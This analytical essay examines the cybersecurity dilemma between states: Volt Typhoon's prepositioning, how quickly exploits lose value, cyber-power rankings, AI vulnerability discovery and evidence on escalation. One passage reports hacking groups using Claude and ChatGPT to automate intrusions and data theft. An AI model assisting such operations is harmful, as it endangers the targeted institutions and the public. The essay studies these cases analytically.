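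A patient spy would also keep stealing passwords, since people change them. The intruders' interest in control systems is harder to explain as spying, especially at small utilities. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) described a general shift in Chinese activity from espionage towards prepositioning.

China denies the accusation. Since 2024 its officials have promoted a state computer-security centre's claim that Volt Typhoon is a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies invented the link to Beijing. The claim does not explain why criminals would spend five years in a water company's network without asking for money.

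Even if the agencies are right about prepositioning, they have not established what Beijing plans to do. Their warning concerned attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict", and American planners could have said the same of Nitro Zeus. The intrusions would look much the same whether China wanted the access to deter American intervention in a war over Taiwan, to hamper that intervention if it came, or to open a war it had already decided on.

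The newest evidence makes Volt Typhoon's aims less clear. On 28 October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, described a relay network it calls Silent Train. The hackers route their traffic through a chain of hijacked routers and other devices, which they take apart after one session. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that they could build a new chain in less than two minutes. They have also exploited at least four zero-days. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group used Silent Train to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that, according to DiMolfetta's sources, Energy Department facilities and utilities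 were affected.

Most of the targets Lumen saw, however, were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, all of which have secrets worth stealing. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) reports that the hackers also used Silent Train to take data out. Cisco researchers found that a group with largely overlapping infrastructure was copying the keys that protect network traffic, which would be useful for eavesdropping. The 2024 argument that the targets and behaviour did not fit espionage is much weaker for these victims.

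Lumen still thinks the group was preparing for disruption, because it concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, which Lumen links to military networks serving the Indo-Pacific. Its lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned that Silent Train does not give a complete picture of Volt Typhoon's activity. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, reports that American officials think the targets suit intelligence gathering but would also let an attacker shut off power or block access to ports. The group is probably both spying and preparing for disruption. The case for prepositioning remains strong for the utilities, while espionage would explain most of what investigators have made public about the defence networks.

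### Illustration: fear with and without a change of mind

A small model with invented numbers separates two reasons why a discovered intrusion might lead a government to arm. The victim can now show restraint or arm, which here includes breaking into the rival's networks in return. Its payoffs have the same order as in the stag hunt:

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim shows restraint** | 4 | 0 |
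| **Victim arms** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose that from this point on a benign rival shows restraint and a hostile one arms. Let *p* be the victim's estimate of the probability that the rival is benign. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is worth at least as much as arming only if *p* is at least 2/3.

Suppose the victim started at *p* = 0.75, so that it preferred restraint, and then found the intrusion. How far its trust should fall depends on how often it thinks benign states do such things. If it believes that hostile states always intrude and benign ones do so 90 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule gives

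*p* = (0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1) ≈ 0.73

and restraint still pays. If it believes that only 30 per cent of benign states intrude, the same calculation gives 0.47, and the victim arms. With these numbers the tipping point is two-thirds, so a victim that thinks fewer than two in three benign states would have broken in will abandon restraint. Lindsay remarks that awareness of the cybersecurity dilemma may help to disarm it, and Buchanan agrees. In the model, a government that has absorbed his argument would use a figure nearer 90 per cent than 30.

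The intrusion can also change the victim's choice without changing its opinion of the rival. An intruder who can switch off the power can do more harm to a victim that shows restraint towards a rival that turns out to be hostile. If the payoff for lone restraint drops from 0 to −4, restraint is worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average and is the better choice only if *p* is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. The victim that started at 0.75 would then arm even if the discovery had not lowered its trust. If its trust has slipped to 0.73, a smaller drop is enough, and the victim arms as soon as the payoff for lone restraint falls below −0.7.

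Fear can therefore come from misjudging a rival's motives or from real exposure to attack. A rival can correct the misjudgement by explaining itself convincingly, but the exposure remains while its implants are in the grid. Carter's answer about the Russian intruders makes sense because he could reduce the exposure by removing them, without first working out what they wanted.

### Whether attackers have the advantage

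A government is also more likely to arm if it thinks attacking works better than defending. In the model, raising the payoff for arming alone from 3 to 3.5 lifts the threshold from 0.67 to 0.8, again above the victim's starting level of trust. Buchanan told Defense One that there is "nearly universal acknowledgement that offense has the advantage" in cyberspace, and that this belief could push states to strike first.

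Slayton thinks it makes no sense to say that cyberspace as a whole favours attackers or defenders, because computer systems and the organisations that look after them differ too much. Entering and staying in a network connected to the internet is far easier than doing so in an isolated network in a hostile country. Well-run organisations can also make defence cheaper. She would compare particular pairs of adversaries instead, and her own analysis of Stuxnet, often cited as a triumph of attack, found that it probably favoured the defence. She was surprised that Buchanan agreed that attackers have the advantage, since his book describes so many difficulties for them and recommends investment in basic defences.

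In his reply in Nye and colleagues' roundtable, Buchanan denies that he meant to claim a general advantage for the offence, and he agrees that the balance depends on which two states are involved. He adds that academics' views of the balance hardly matter, because "it is perception, not reality, which is most important". He finds a belief that the offence has the advantage today in statements by Obama and by military and intelligence leaders, and in Chinese doctrine, and he compares it with the belief in the offence in 1914. Kello, who reviewed the book separately, thought Buchanan held this belief himself.

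The two scholars disagree less than the exchange first suggests, since Slayton accepts that perceptions create the dilemma. She also explains where those perceptions come from. An official who says that attackers have the advantage is often asking, openly or not, for more money and authority for offensive operations, and the rapid growth of Cyber Command suggests to her that such requests succeed. Security companies add to the fear because they have an interest in alarming people. The officials may be sincere and still be wrong. If she is right, part of a government's fear comes from its own budget disputes and the market for security products, and a rival could do little to reduce that part by behaving better.

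## Why cyber capabilities are secret, short-lived and hard to measure

A state cannot reveal a good exploit as freely as it can display warships at a fleet review, because a rival that learns of the exploit may repair the flaw it uses. This makes it harder for a government to correct a rival that it thinks has misjudged its strength.

### What a state loses by showing an exploit

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call such capabilities clandestine. Unlike a new tank, a clandestine capability may stop working once an enemy learns about it. One of their examples is the alleged American effort to use cyber and electronic means to disable North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korean engineers learned which flaws the Americans were relying on, they could fix them.

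The problem is older than hacking. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and its leaders kept this secret because they feared Moscow would build quieter ones if it found out. A spy ring told Moscow anyway, the Soviets built quieter submarines, and the United States needed years to recover part of its ability to track them.

If a state keeps such a capability secret, it deters nobody. Green and Long compare this to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if America attacks, but doesn't tell America about it. The state can instead announce the capability without proof, but the rival may think it is bluffing. If the state demonstrates the capability, the rival will believe it, but will then study the demonstration to find a countermeasure.

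States reveal some secrets. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, said in 2016, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) argue that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the rival might be unable to counter it.

Two cases from the 1980s show how these tests work. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The United States kept the programme secret because it had nothing else like it and Soviet engineers could probably have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepts of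 Soviet air defence radio to prove that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept such traffic was useful but not unique. To counter it, the Soviet Union would have needed new codes and procedures, which would have been expensive and which its air defence forces were likely to resist.

Most zero-days hold up badly once they are revealed, because a software maker that learns of a flaw can often repair it within weeks. A state that has several other ways into the same system loses less by giving one up.

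In a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) recommends that a state reveal what it can do but hide how it does it. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets know that the technology worked while feeding them false technical details, and in 1988 the CIA had still seen no Soviet countermeasure. A state could try the same with hacking by causing a visible effect without leaving evidence of how it got in. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, question the common claim that a cyberweapon works only once. The exploit keeps working until the victim has noticed the attack, found the flaw, taken the code apart, and written and installed a patch.

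The most famous leak of exploits shows how long that can take. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had patched the flaw a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, so EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when it became public.

EternalBlue still worked on every machine without the patch. In May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom. WannaCry reached about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals before a security researcher found a way to switch it off. American officials blamed North Korea. In June Sandworm used EternalBlue in NotPetya. Buchanan says in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that NotPetya probably did more than $10 billion in damage.

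The NSA immediately lost its exclusive use of the exploit, and the exploit lost most of its value against well-run networks. It stayed useful against badly run networks for months, but now anybody could use it. A state that reveals an exploit may therefore give third parties the ability to attack before it loses that ability itself.

### How long an exploit lasts

An exploit can stop working even if nobody leaks it. In *A Matter of Time*, Max Smeets examines perishability, the tendency of a capability to lose its value with time, use or disclosure. He argues that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in kind as well as degree, because their ability to do harm is temporary. How long that ability lasts depends on the flaw they exploit, the access they need, the code that does the damage, and who is attacking and defending. By comparison, the newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years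 old when Smeets wrote.

The best data on how long exploits last come from the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). It uses the records of a private group of vulnerability researchers, given the name BUSBY in the study, which cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. At the end of that period, about 40 per cent of the exploits relied on flaws that had become public and 38 per cent on flaws that had not. The rest relied on flaws whose status was uncertain, or that had disappeared from the latest version of the software when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons.

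Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits last using the 127 that had a known starting date and a clear status. The mean was 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, half lasted less than about five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

The mean is partly extrapolated, because many exploits were still alive when the data ended. Ablon and Bogart filled the gap with a curve that assumes the same risk of death at every age. It predicts that a quarter of exploits die within 2.0 years and half within 4.8. This is fairly close to what they observed, though young exploits died a little faster than predicted.

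Their other well-known figure is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year. This does not match the mean life of 6.9 years, which at a constant risk would imply a loss of about 13.5 per cent a year. The lower figure is the median of several yearly rates, so years with unusually many disclosures have little effect on it, and it includes exploits that the estimate of the mean left out. The result also depends heavily on the period chosen. The median over 90 days was below 1 per cent, while the share over the whole fourteen years was 40 per cent.

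All this evidence comes from one group, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the sample is small and perhaps unusual. It also notes that Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry more that a hostile agency will find the same flaw and keep quiet. In RAND's data, an exploit would count as alive even if China had also discovered it. BUSBY withheld an estimated 20 to 30 of its later exploits because they related to current operations. These were probably still working, so the true mean lifespan may be somewhat longer.

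The researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought most of their exploits had stopped working because programmers changed the code, and fewer because somebody else had found the flaw. None believed that a customer's use of an exploit, or a leak like that of the Shadow Brokers, had disabled one. They might not know, however, since customers do not tell them how they use the exploits they buy. Even so, ordinary software maintenance may disable more exploits than exposure in an attack does.

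### Illustration: a chain of three exploits

A serious operation often needs several exploits at once. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days in Microsoft software. If an exploit has a constant risk of ceasing to work and lasts *L* years on average, it still works after *t* years with probability e^(−*t*/*L*). A chain of three works only if all three do, so if they fail independently, the chain still works after *t* years with probability e^(−3*t*/*L*).

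The table compares RAND's estimate with a much shorter mean life of one year. The shorter figure is invented, but the exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders and later lost lasted only about 1.4 years on average. In the last row, the attacker has one spare for each of the three exploits, and the spares decay at the same rate.

| Probability of still working after one year | Mean life 6.9 years | Mean life 1 year |
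|---|---|---|
| One exploit | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| A chain of three | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| A chain of three with one spare for each | 0.95 | 0.22 |

With the longer mean life, a planner can prepare an attack and expect it to still work next year, and a few spare exploits make that nearly certain. With the shorter mean life, the chain has an even chance of being broken within twelve weeks, and one spare per exploit is not enough. A single software update might remove several exploits together, in which case chains would last longer on average than the table suggests, but spares would help less.

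### Whether decay makes states strike early

Strategists disagree about what a state will do with a cyberweapon that is losing its effectiveness. Andrew Krepinevich thinks the state faces a "use-it-or-lose-it" choice and may attack before its advantage disappears. Martin Libicki expects the state to wait. He compares a cyberweapon to surprise, which a state should save for when it needs it most.

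The disagreement is partly about what an attack today would be worth. Suppose a chain of exploits would be worth 100 to a state in a war, and the state sees a one-in-five chance that war will come a year from now. If exploits have a mean life of 6.9 years, the chain has a 0.65 chance of still working then, so waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.65 × 100, or 13. If they have a mean life of one year, waiting is worth only 1. A state that could gain 5 by attacking today would wait in the first case and attack in the second, so the pressure Krepinevich describes exists. But an unprovoked attack on a rival's power grid could bring retaliation or war, and most states would expect to lose by it. For those states, attacking today would be unattractive however quickly exploits decay.

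Nitro Zeus fits Libicki's view better. The United States was bound to lose its access to Iranian networks eventually, yet it shelved the plan. One case is weak evidence, but this is the kind of case where "use it or lose it" should have applied.

Krepinevich's argument seems stronger once a crisis has begun, because an attack may then look worthwhile. But exploits normally expire too slowly to matter much in a crisis. Even if each exploit lasts only a year on average, a chain of three has about a 6 per cent chance of breaking in any given week. The attacker has more to fear from a frightened victim that starts to search its networks, change its passwords and disconnect its most important machines. An intruder that expects this could lose most of its access in days. That risk of discovery gives it a reason to attack first, and would do so even if exploits never aged.

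In Nye and colleagues' roundtable, however, Lindsay points out that a failed attack exposes the exploits behind it and so ends any spying that depended on them. A state that only spies keeps its source of information until someone notices, so he thinks states have a reason to keep spying rather than attack.

The state can also use a perishable exploit without attacking anyone. It can break in while the exploit works, steal passwords and leave an implant, and it may not need the exploit again. The exploit's short life is therefore a stronger reason to intrude early than to attack early. This is somewhat reassuring, but early intrusions start the cybersecurity dilemma.

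### What the rankings count

Several institutes have tried to rank states by cyber power. Harvard's Belfer Center published a National Cyber Power Index in 2020 that scored 30 countries on seven objectives, including surveillance, defence and attack. For each objective, it combined indicators of a government's intent and capability, all from public sources. In 2021, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, assessed 15 countries more qualitatively in seven areas, such as doctrine, command, resilience and offensive capability, and sorted them into three tiers.

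The Belfer index and the IISS assessment both put the United States first but disagree further down. The Belfer index had Japan in its top ten and Israel outside it, while the IISS put Israel in its second tier and Japan in its third. Much of the difference comes from what each institute set out to measure. A small, very skilled hacking unit may leave almost no public evidence, unlike good laws, a large technology industry and a published strategy, which leave a great deal.

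Outsiders can find a government's cyber strategies, budgets, military units and past attacks. These give some indication of how seriously it takes cyber operations and how much it could do in the long run, but very little of whether it could turn off a particular rival's electricity next month. That depends on how good its hackers are, which networks they are already in and which exploits they have not yet used. A state that published its access or its unused exploits would lose them, so anyone compiling an index of cyber power has to leave them out or guess.

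Even a full list of a state's exploits would be a poor measure of its capability, because it would not show how quickly the state could replace them. A state that wants to keep thirty working exploits has to replace about four a year if their mean life is 6.9 years, and thirty a year if it is one year. Ablon and Bogart found that once researchers had a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to write the exploit. Two states with equal stockpiles could therefore have very different ones within a few months.

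Governments have trouble measuring their own capabilities too. The United States limits knowledge of its most secret programmes to small groups, and Green and Long report that even players in classified war games often do not know what a secret weapon does. One game designer called such weapons "magic pixie dust", because players have to trust that they exist and will work. Very few officials know about all the programmes, and they are too busy to think about how to combine them. Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may fail in use. This happened to Sandworm's hackers in 2016, when they entered the network addresses at the Kyiv substation in the wrong order.

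Weapons in plain view can also mislead. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked formidable with their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships kept better missiles out of sight in their hulls. An observer could at least count the Soviet ships and watch them at sea.

### Why some knowledge can be worse than none

Buchanan adds a third variable to the two that Jervis used. It is how reliable and timely a state's information about its rival's capabilities is, relative to how quickly the rival develops and deploys them. According to Slayton's summary in the roundtable, Buchanan thinks the situation is most dangerous when a state has some of this information but is still very uncertain. He thinks cybersecurity fits this description.

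A state that sees a rival's programme growing but cannot tell how large or how good it is has to guess, and its planners' job is to consider the worst case. The British naval scare of 1909 came from such partial knowledge. A state that knew nothing of the programme would have nothing to react to, while one that knew all about it could match it, bargain over it or decide that it was harmless.

Cyber capabilities change so quickly that intelligence about them soon goes out of date. Battleships took so long to build that a year-old report on them was still useful, but a report that old on a rival's exploits may describe tools that no longer work and miss all the new ones. The Snowden files and the Shadow Brokers leak gave Moscow and Beijing an unusually detailed view of American hacking, but the information was already some time out of date. They could be sure that the NSA had built a great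 deal, but they could not know how much it had left or what it had built since.

Buchanan's second new variable, the lack of a clear status quo, makes such glimpses harder to interpret. The security dilemma usually assumes a status quo against which a threatening move stands out. The nuclear powers eventually reached some common understanding of what missiles and missile defences meant. States have agreed on very little about hacking, so a victim that finds an implant may not know whether its rival has done something new or something it has done for years.

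But ignorance can also be dangerous. *Conceal or Reveal* argues that a rival unaware of a clandestine capability will not be deterred by it, and could start a confrontation that it would have avoided had it known the real balance of power. Buchanan's ranking is therefore more convincing for spirals of fear than for wars in general, since overconfidence can also lead a state into war. The ranking is also hard to test. A historian would have to know both what a state's rivals had hidden and what the state believed about them, and the hacking capabilities that rivals hid are mostly still secret.

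### What changes when a machine finds the flaws

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. According to ChinaTalk, it found flaws in code that all the main operating systems and browsers use. One, in widely used open-source software, was 27 years old. Human experts and millions of automated tests had missed such flaws for decades. Anthropic also reported that Mythos had completed a simulated network break-in that would have taken a person ten hours.

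Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave about 40 companies, including Apple and Google, access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before anyone else had a similar model. It promised to report after 90 days which flaws the companies had fixed.

Most of what is known about Mythos's hacking ability comes from Anthropic. Buchanan, who considered it by far the best automated system of its kind, advises the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, supplied some independent evidence in May 2026. It estimated that an early version of Mythos could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours half the time, and said its tests could not reliably measure anything beyond that. METR's tests are not specifically about breaking into networks, so they support the general claim that Mythos is very capable more than the specific claims about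 hacking.

If many people have such models, exploits may not last as long as they did in RAND's data. Ablon and Bogart suggest that few outsiders found BUSBY's flaws partly because other researchers were using different methods to look for different flaws. They add that even deeply buried flaws could turn up repeatedly if everyone used the same technique. Companies and spy agencies that run similar models over the same code are using nearly the same technique. Any flaw that a Glasswing company repairs may be one that an agency was keeping for its own use.

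The same models would also help the agency find a replacement. How much defenders gain depends on how many flaws there are. If software contains only a few serious flaws, machines could find and remove most of them, and attackers would run short of flaws to exploit. If there are many, each repair makes little difference, and the side with more computing power finds new ones faster. RAND's data fit either possibility, because two searchers will seldom find the same flaw whether flaws are plentiful or very hard to find.

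A fix also has no effect until someone installs it. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official who spoke to ChinaTalk alongside Buchanan, describes a race between attackers who know of a flaw and defenders who must identify it, fix it and distribute the fix. Browsers update themselves within days, but power companies and other utilities may run their systems for months or years without shutting them down, and some software no longer has a maker to fix it. Exploits for phones and browsers could therefore become short-lived while exploits for power grids remain usable for years. States that want to preposition in infrastructure would be the last to suffer from faster discovery of flaws. They could also study each new patch to learn what flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw in networks that are slow to install the patch.

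Buchanan thinks a state with something like Mythos would want it for spying and prepositioning. Owning such a model might bring some prestige or even deter a rival, but a government that wanted to use it offensively would, he imagines, "want this kept quiet so that people don't go looking for it". Publicity prompts everyone else to search their own code. He adds that hacking has always been better for quietly gaining an advantage than for changing a rival's behaviour, and he doesn't think Mythos alters that. His connection with Anthropic is a reason for caution when he praises Glasswing, but this argument follows from Green and Long's reasoning and does not depend on his opinion of the company. An announcement like Anthropic's is therefore little evidence of what governments have, because a state that had built such a model first would have had good reason to keep it secret.

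Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that AI will help defenders more than attackers. Attackers rely on deception, which defenders have to detect, and he thinks today's models are much better at detecting it than at producing it. The models reproduce patterns from their training data, so they do well at routine work and badly at the original, cunning work of the best hackers. Defenders of large organisations also have the most data to train models on. He therefore expects the defenders' advantage to be greatest where the stakes are highest.

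He tests this against three cases:

- Xbow, an AI system from a company of the same name, led the rankings on the vulnerability-reporting site HackerOne in June 2025. It had submitted nearly 1,000 flaws, but many were fairly basic.
- In 2025 a Chinese state group used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an operation against about 30 targets. It got into only a few of them, mostly with well-known tools, and Claude sometimes invented passwords.
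- A small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, and needed more than 1,000 separate prompts to do it. A month earlier, another group had taken over fifteen times as much without AI.

Maschmeyer concludes that AI has made hackers more efficient, especially less skilled ones, but has not made the best ones more effective. Mythos, which he does not discuss, casts doubt on part of this. He thought that models became less useful as hackers moved from finding flaws to writing exploits, and that people still outperformed them on the most prized flaws. If Anthropic's account is right, Mythos is excellent at both.

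His point about deception is harder to dismiss. A model can take its time looking for flaws in software on its owner's computers, where nobody is watching, but it is harder to hide for months in a network whose staff are looking for intruders. Sulmeyer nevertheless suggests that AI could help most at this stage, by learning what normal activity looks like and imitating it. He thinks it may help least with the final effect. If so, attackers who want to sabotage a power grid would still have to learn how to run its equipment, and targeted sabotage could remain slow even if breaking in became quick.

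Maschmeyer's forecast depends on both sides adopting AI, defenders installing patches much faster than they do now, and models keeping their present weaknesses. Even then, he warns that a stronger defence could lead states that can no longer count on steady, low-level hacking to gamble on a single dramatic strike, which would raise the risk of unintended escalation.

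## How states have reacted to intrusions and cyberattacks

If Buchanan is right, a state that finds a rival inside an important network should be alarmed and respond, and its response should alarm the rival. States have been catching each other's hackers for about thirty years. They have complained, imposed sanctions, indicted hackers and hacked back. But Healey and Jervis (2020) reviewed the public record in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* and found no state that had answered another state's cyberattack with armed force.

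Whether this counts against Buchanan depends partly on what "escalation" means. It can mean that hacking becomes more frequent or more damaging, or that a dispute about hacking leads to armed conflict. Healey and Jervis see plenty of the first kind, citing Stuxnet, the attacks on American banks and on Sony, the Ukrainian power cuts and NotPetya. They compare the trend to a ratchet, which turns only one way. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, keeps a list of state-sponsored operations that, according to Nye and colleagues, has one entry for 2005 and more than twenty for a single year about a decade later. Some of that rise probably comes from better detection. Escalation into armed conflict is the more serious prediction, and researchers have tested it with records of real incidents, war games and surveys.

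### Counting incidents between rivals

The longest-running attempt to count cyber conflict began with *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014), which collected incidents between pairs of states with a history of hostility. According to an early summary reproduced on Shostack + Friends Blog (2012), only 20 of 124 such pairs had engaged in cyber conflict over those years, with 95 attacks between them.

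The researchers have since expanded the collection, called the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (a "dyad" is a pair of states). One entry can cover thousands of separate break-ins if they belong to the same operation. Each entry in the latest version is based on a news report and a technical report, and several people check it. The table compares figures from *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) with figures for the later version from Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*.

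| | 2000–2016 | 2000–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 272 | 433 |
| Espionage | 54% | 61% |
| Disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic | 33% | 28% |
| Degradation, meaning damage to networks or what they control | 13% | 11% |
| Incidents followed by a political concession | 4% | 3% |

The totals vary slightly between publications. Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023) give 429 incidents for the later version. The team scores severity from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death). A few incidents score five or six, and none scores higher.

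Valeriano and Jensen also looked for retaliation. Of the 272 operations in the earlier version, 89 drew a cyber response within a year. In 54 of these the response was minor, such as a defaced website. Another 25 drew American counterattacks on Russian and Chinese hackers who had repeatedly broken into American networks. The remaining ten, about 4 per cent of the 272, drew some other response that was more than minor. Victims that did respond usually matched the severity of the original attack.

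The count of responses may be too high, because when two states hack each other all the time, it is hard to know whether one operation was a reply to another. It may also be too low, because a state can retaliate secretly without being caught. Washington Monthly pointed out early on that the researchers depend heavily on media reports, and that reported incidents may differ from unreported ones. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF (2016) added that a list of pairs of states misses the criminals, companies and volunteers who do much of the hacking.

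In an early analysis of the 2001–2011 data, the researchers reported in Duck of Minerva that cyber incidents generally had no statistically significant effect on relations between rivals, but that flooding a website with traffic made relations worse. This is odd because such attacks are short and do little damage. However, anyone who tries to visit the site can see that it is down. Perhaps a government finds it easier to overlook a serious theft that only its own investigators know about than a trivial attack that its voters notice.

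### The hardest cases

Israel came closest to answering hacking with military force. In May 2019, during several days of rocket fire from Gaza and Israeli airstrikes, the Israeli military destroyed a building that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit. Israel said it had already stopped the unit's attempted attack. According to Healey and Jervis, the Israelis gave a warning, so the building was empty when they hit it. The strike shows that a government may treat hackers as military targets in a war. Because Hamas is not a state and the two sides were already fighting, the strike is little evidence of whether hacking can start a war.

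States have reacted cautiously to cyberattacks by other states. In 2022, after Iran attacked Albanian government networks, Albania considered invoking Article 5, the clause of the NATO treaty under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. It expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

The invasion of Ukraine was a more severe test. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The attack also disrupted businesses in NATO countries, including a German company that lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States waited until May to blame Russia publicly, and none of them responded with force. They may be generally inclined to restraint, or they may have been occupied that week with the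 much larger danger of the war itself.

Hacking also supported the American operation in Venezuela in January 2026. Caracas briefly lost power as American forces went in, which *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites as a well-timed cyber effect. Washington had already decided to use force by then, so this cyberattack, like the one on Viasat, did not cause the violence it accompanied.

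### What players do in war games

Real crises are rare and their records are mostly secret, so researchers also study war games. Jacquelyn Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* describes six games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. Each had 150 to 200 players, drawn from government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of American power to resolve a crisis. The opponents, the severity of the crisis and the players changed from game to game.

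The players' caution about hacking hardly changed. In five of the six games, they launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack, and some feared that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war". Lindsay, who discusses Schneider's research in Nye and colleagues' roundtable, reports that once fighting was under way, players objected instead that cyber operations were less effective than conventional weapons.

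The American team was just as restrained when the other side attacked. It did not retaliate for a cyberattack in any of the six games, even though some of the attacks were enormous and one had effects in allied countries comparable to those of a nuclear weapon. The organisers told the players who was responsible, so doubts about the culprit cannot explain the restraint. One player said, "This is cyber—it's different psychologically."

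Schneider offers several possible reasons. Americans may feel unusually exposed to hacking and have such strong conventional forces that they see no need to start it. Years of talk about "strategic" cyber weapons may have led officials to extend the nuclear taboo to them. Or hacking may not provoke the anger and fear that people feel when someone shoots at them. Only the last reason would clearly apply to other countries.

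The exception was a game in which the American team's leader was very willing to take risks. This team opened with cyberattacks on civilian and military targets, then launched a large conventional offensive. Six games are a small sample, however many people played in each, and one aggressive leader was enough to break the pattern. All the players were also American, and nobody knows whether Chinese or Russian officials would behave the same way. The Monkey Cage (2018) describes other games in which people playing the Chinese leadership preferred to wait and gather intelligence, but role-playing is weak evidence of how real Chinese leaders would act.

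Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, ran a much larger experiment using a game called Tantalus, which 1,090 people played in 394 sessions. Players chose an action, heard any threats from the others, and could then change their minds before the action took effect. This let the researchers see when a threat had stopped an attack that would otherwise have happened. Threats worked about as well against planned cyberattacks as against planned conventional ones. But players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack, and seemed to accept hacking as inevitable. If governments think the same way, some of their apparent restraint is resignation, and it could disappear if they came to believe that threats worked.

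### What the public would support

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider wanted to know whether voters would push a government to retaliate. They report in Good Authority that they recruited almost 1,100 Americans online and asked each to read about an attack on critical infrastructure, then say which responses they would support. The attackers used hacking, airstrikes or nuclear weapons, and the damage varied independently of the method.

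The method mattered even when the results were the same. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliating with airstrikes was as follows:

- 42 per cent after a cyberattack
- 55 per cent after a conventional attack
- 62 per cent after a nuclear attack

Kreps and Schneider suggest that people struggle to picture a cyberattack with mass casualties because none has happened. People may also expect the culprit to be harder to identify, and the deaths from a failed water or power supply would come days after the attack. Kreps and Schneider also think it matters that hacking lacks the visible violence that frightens people. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of support for retaliation, gives a reason to doubt that last explanation, citing research in which cyberterrorism and conventional terrorism had similar psychological effects.

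The gap between 42 and 55 per cent is fairly large, but each figure comes from only part of the sample because respondents were divided among the scenarios. Still, 42 per cent is a substantial share to support bombing another country over a cyberattack, even a very lethal one. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans favour retaliation in kind and become more willing to go further as the harm increases. Since real cyberattacks have killed few people, if any, the public's mild reaction so far may be due more to the limited harm than to the method.

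### Why states hold back

Lindsay thinks Buchanan has the relationship between hacking and escalation partly backwards. He argues that states hack when they want to compete without provoking a war, and choose operations they expect the victim to tolerate. The victim usually also wants to avoid war, so it does nothing, imposes sanctions or retaliates quietly.

States can use cyberattacks to respond to a provocation without military force. In June 2019, after Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, Donald Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people and allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond with violence. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian aircraft near the Syrian border, someone flooded Turkish banks and government websites with traffic. Valeriano and Jensen treat this as a Russian substitute for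 a military reply.

Lindsay also argues that spying can make war less likely because it informs both sides. During the Cold War, American and Soviet agencies intruded on each other constantly. They learned what the other side cared about and where it would resist, and Soviet leaders discovered some of the weaknesses in their own nuclear forces by noticing how hard the Americans worked to exploit them. A state that finds a rival deep inside its military networks may conclude that it would lose a war, and make concessions to avoid one. One study in *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats* offers some support, finding that a state that loses information to hackers may respond with a minor threat or military action, but that the two sides also become more likely to reach a bargain before a full-scale war.

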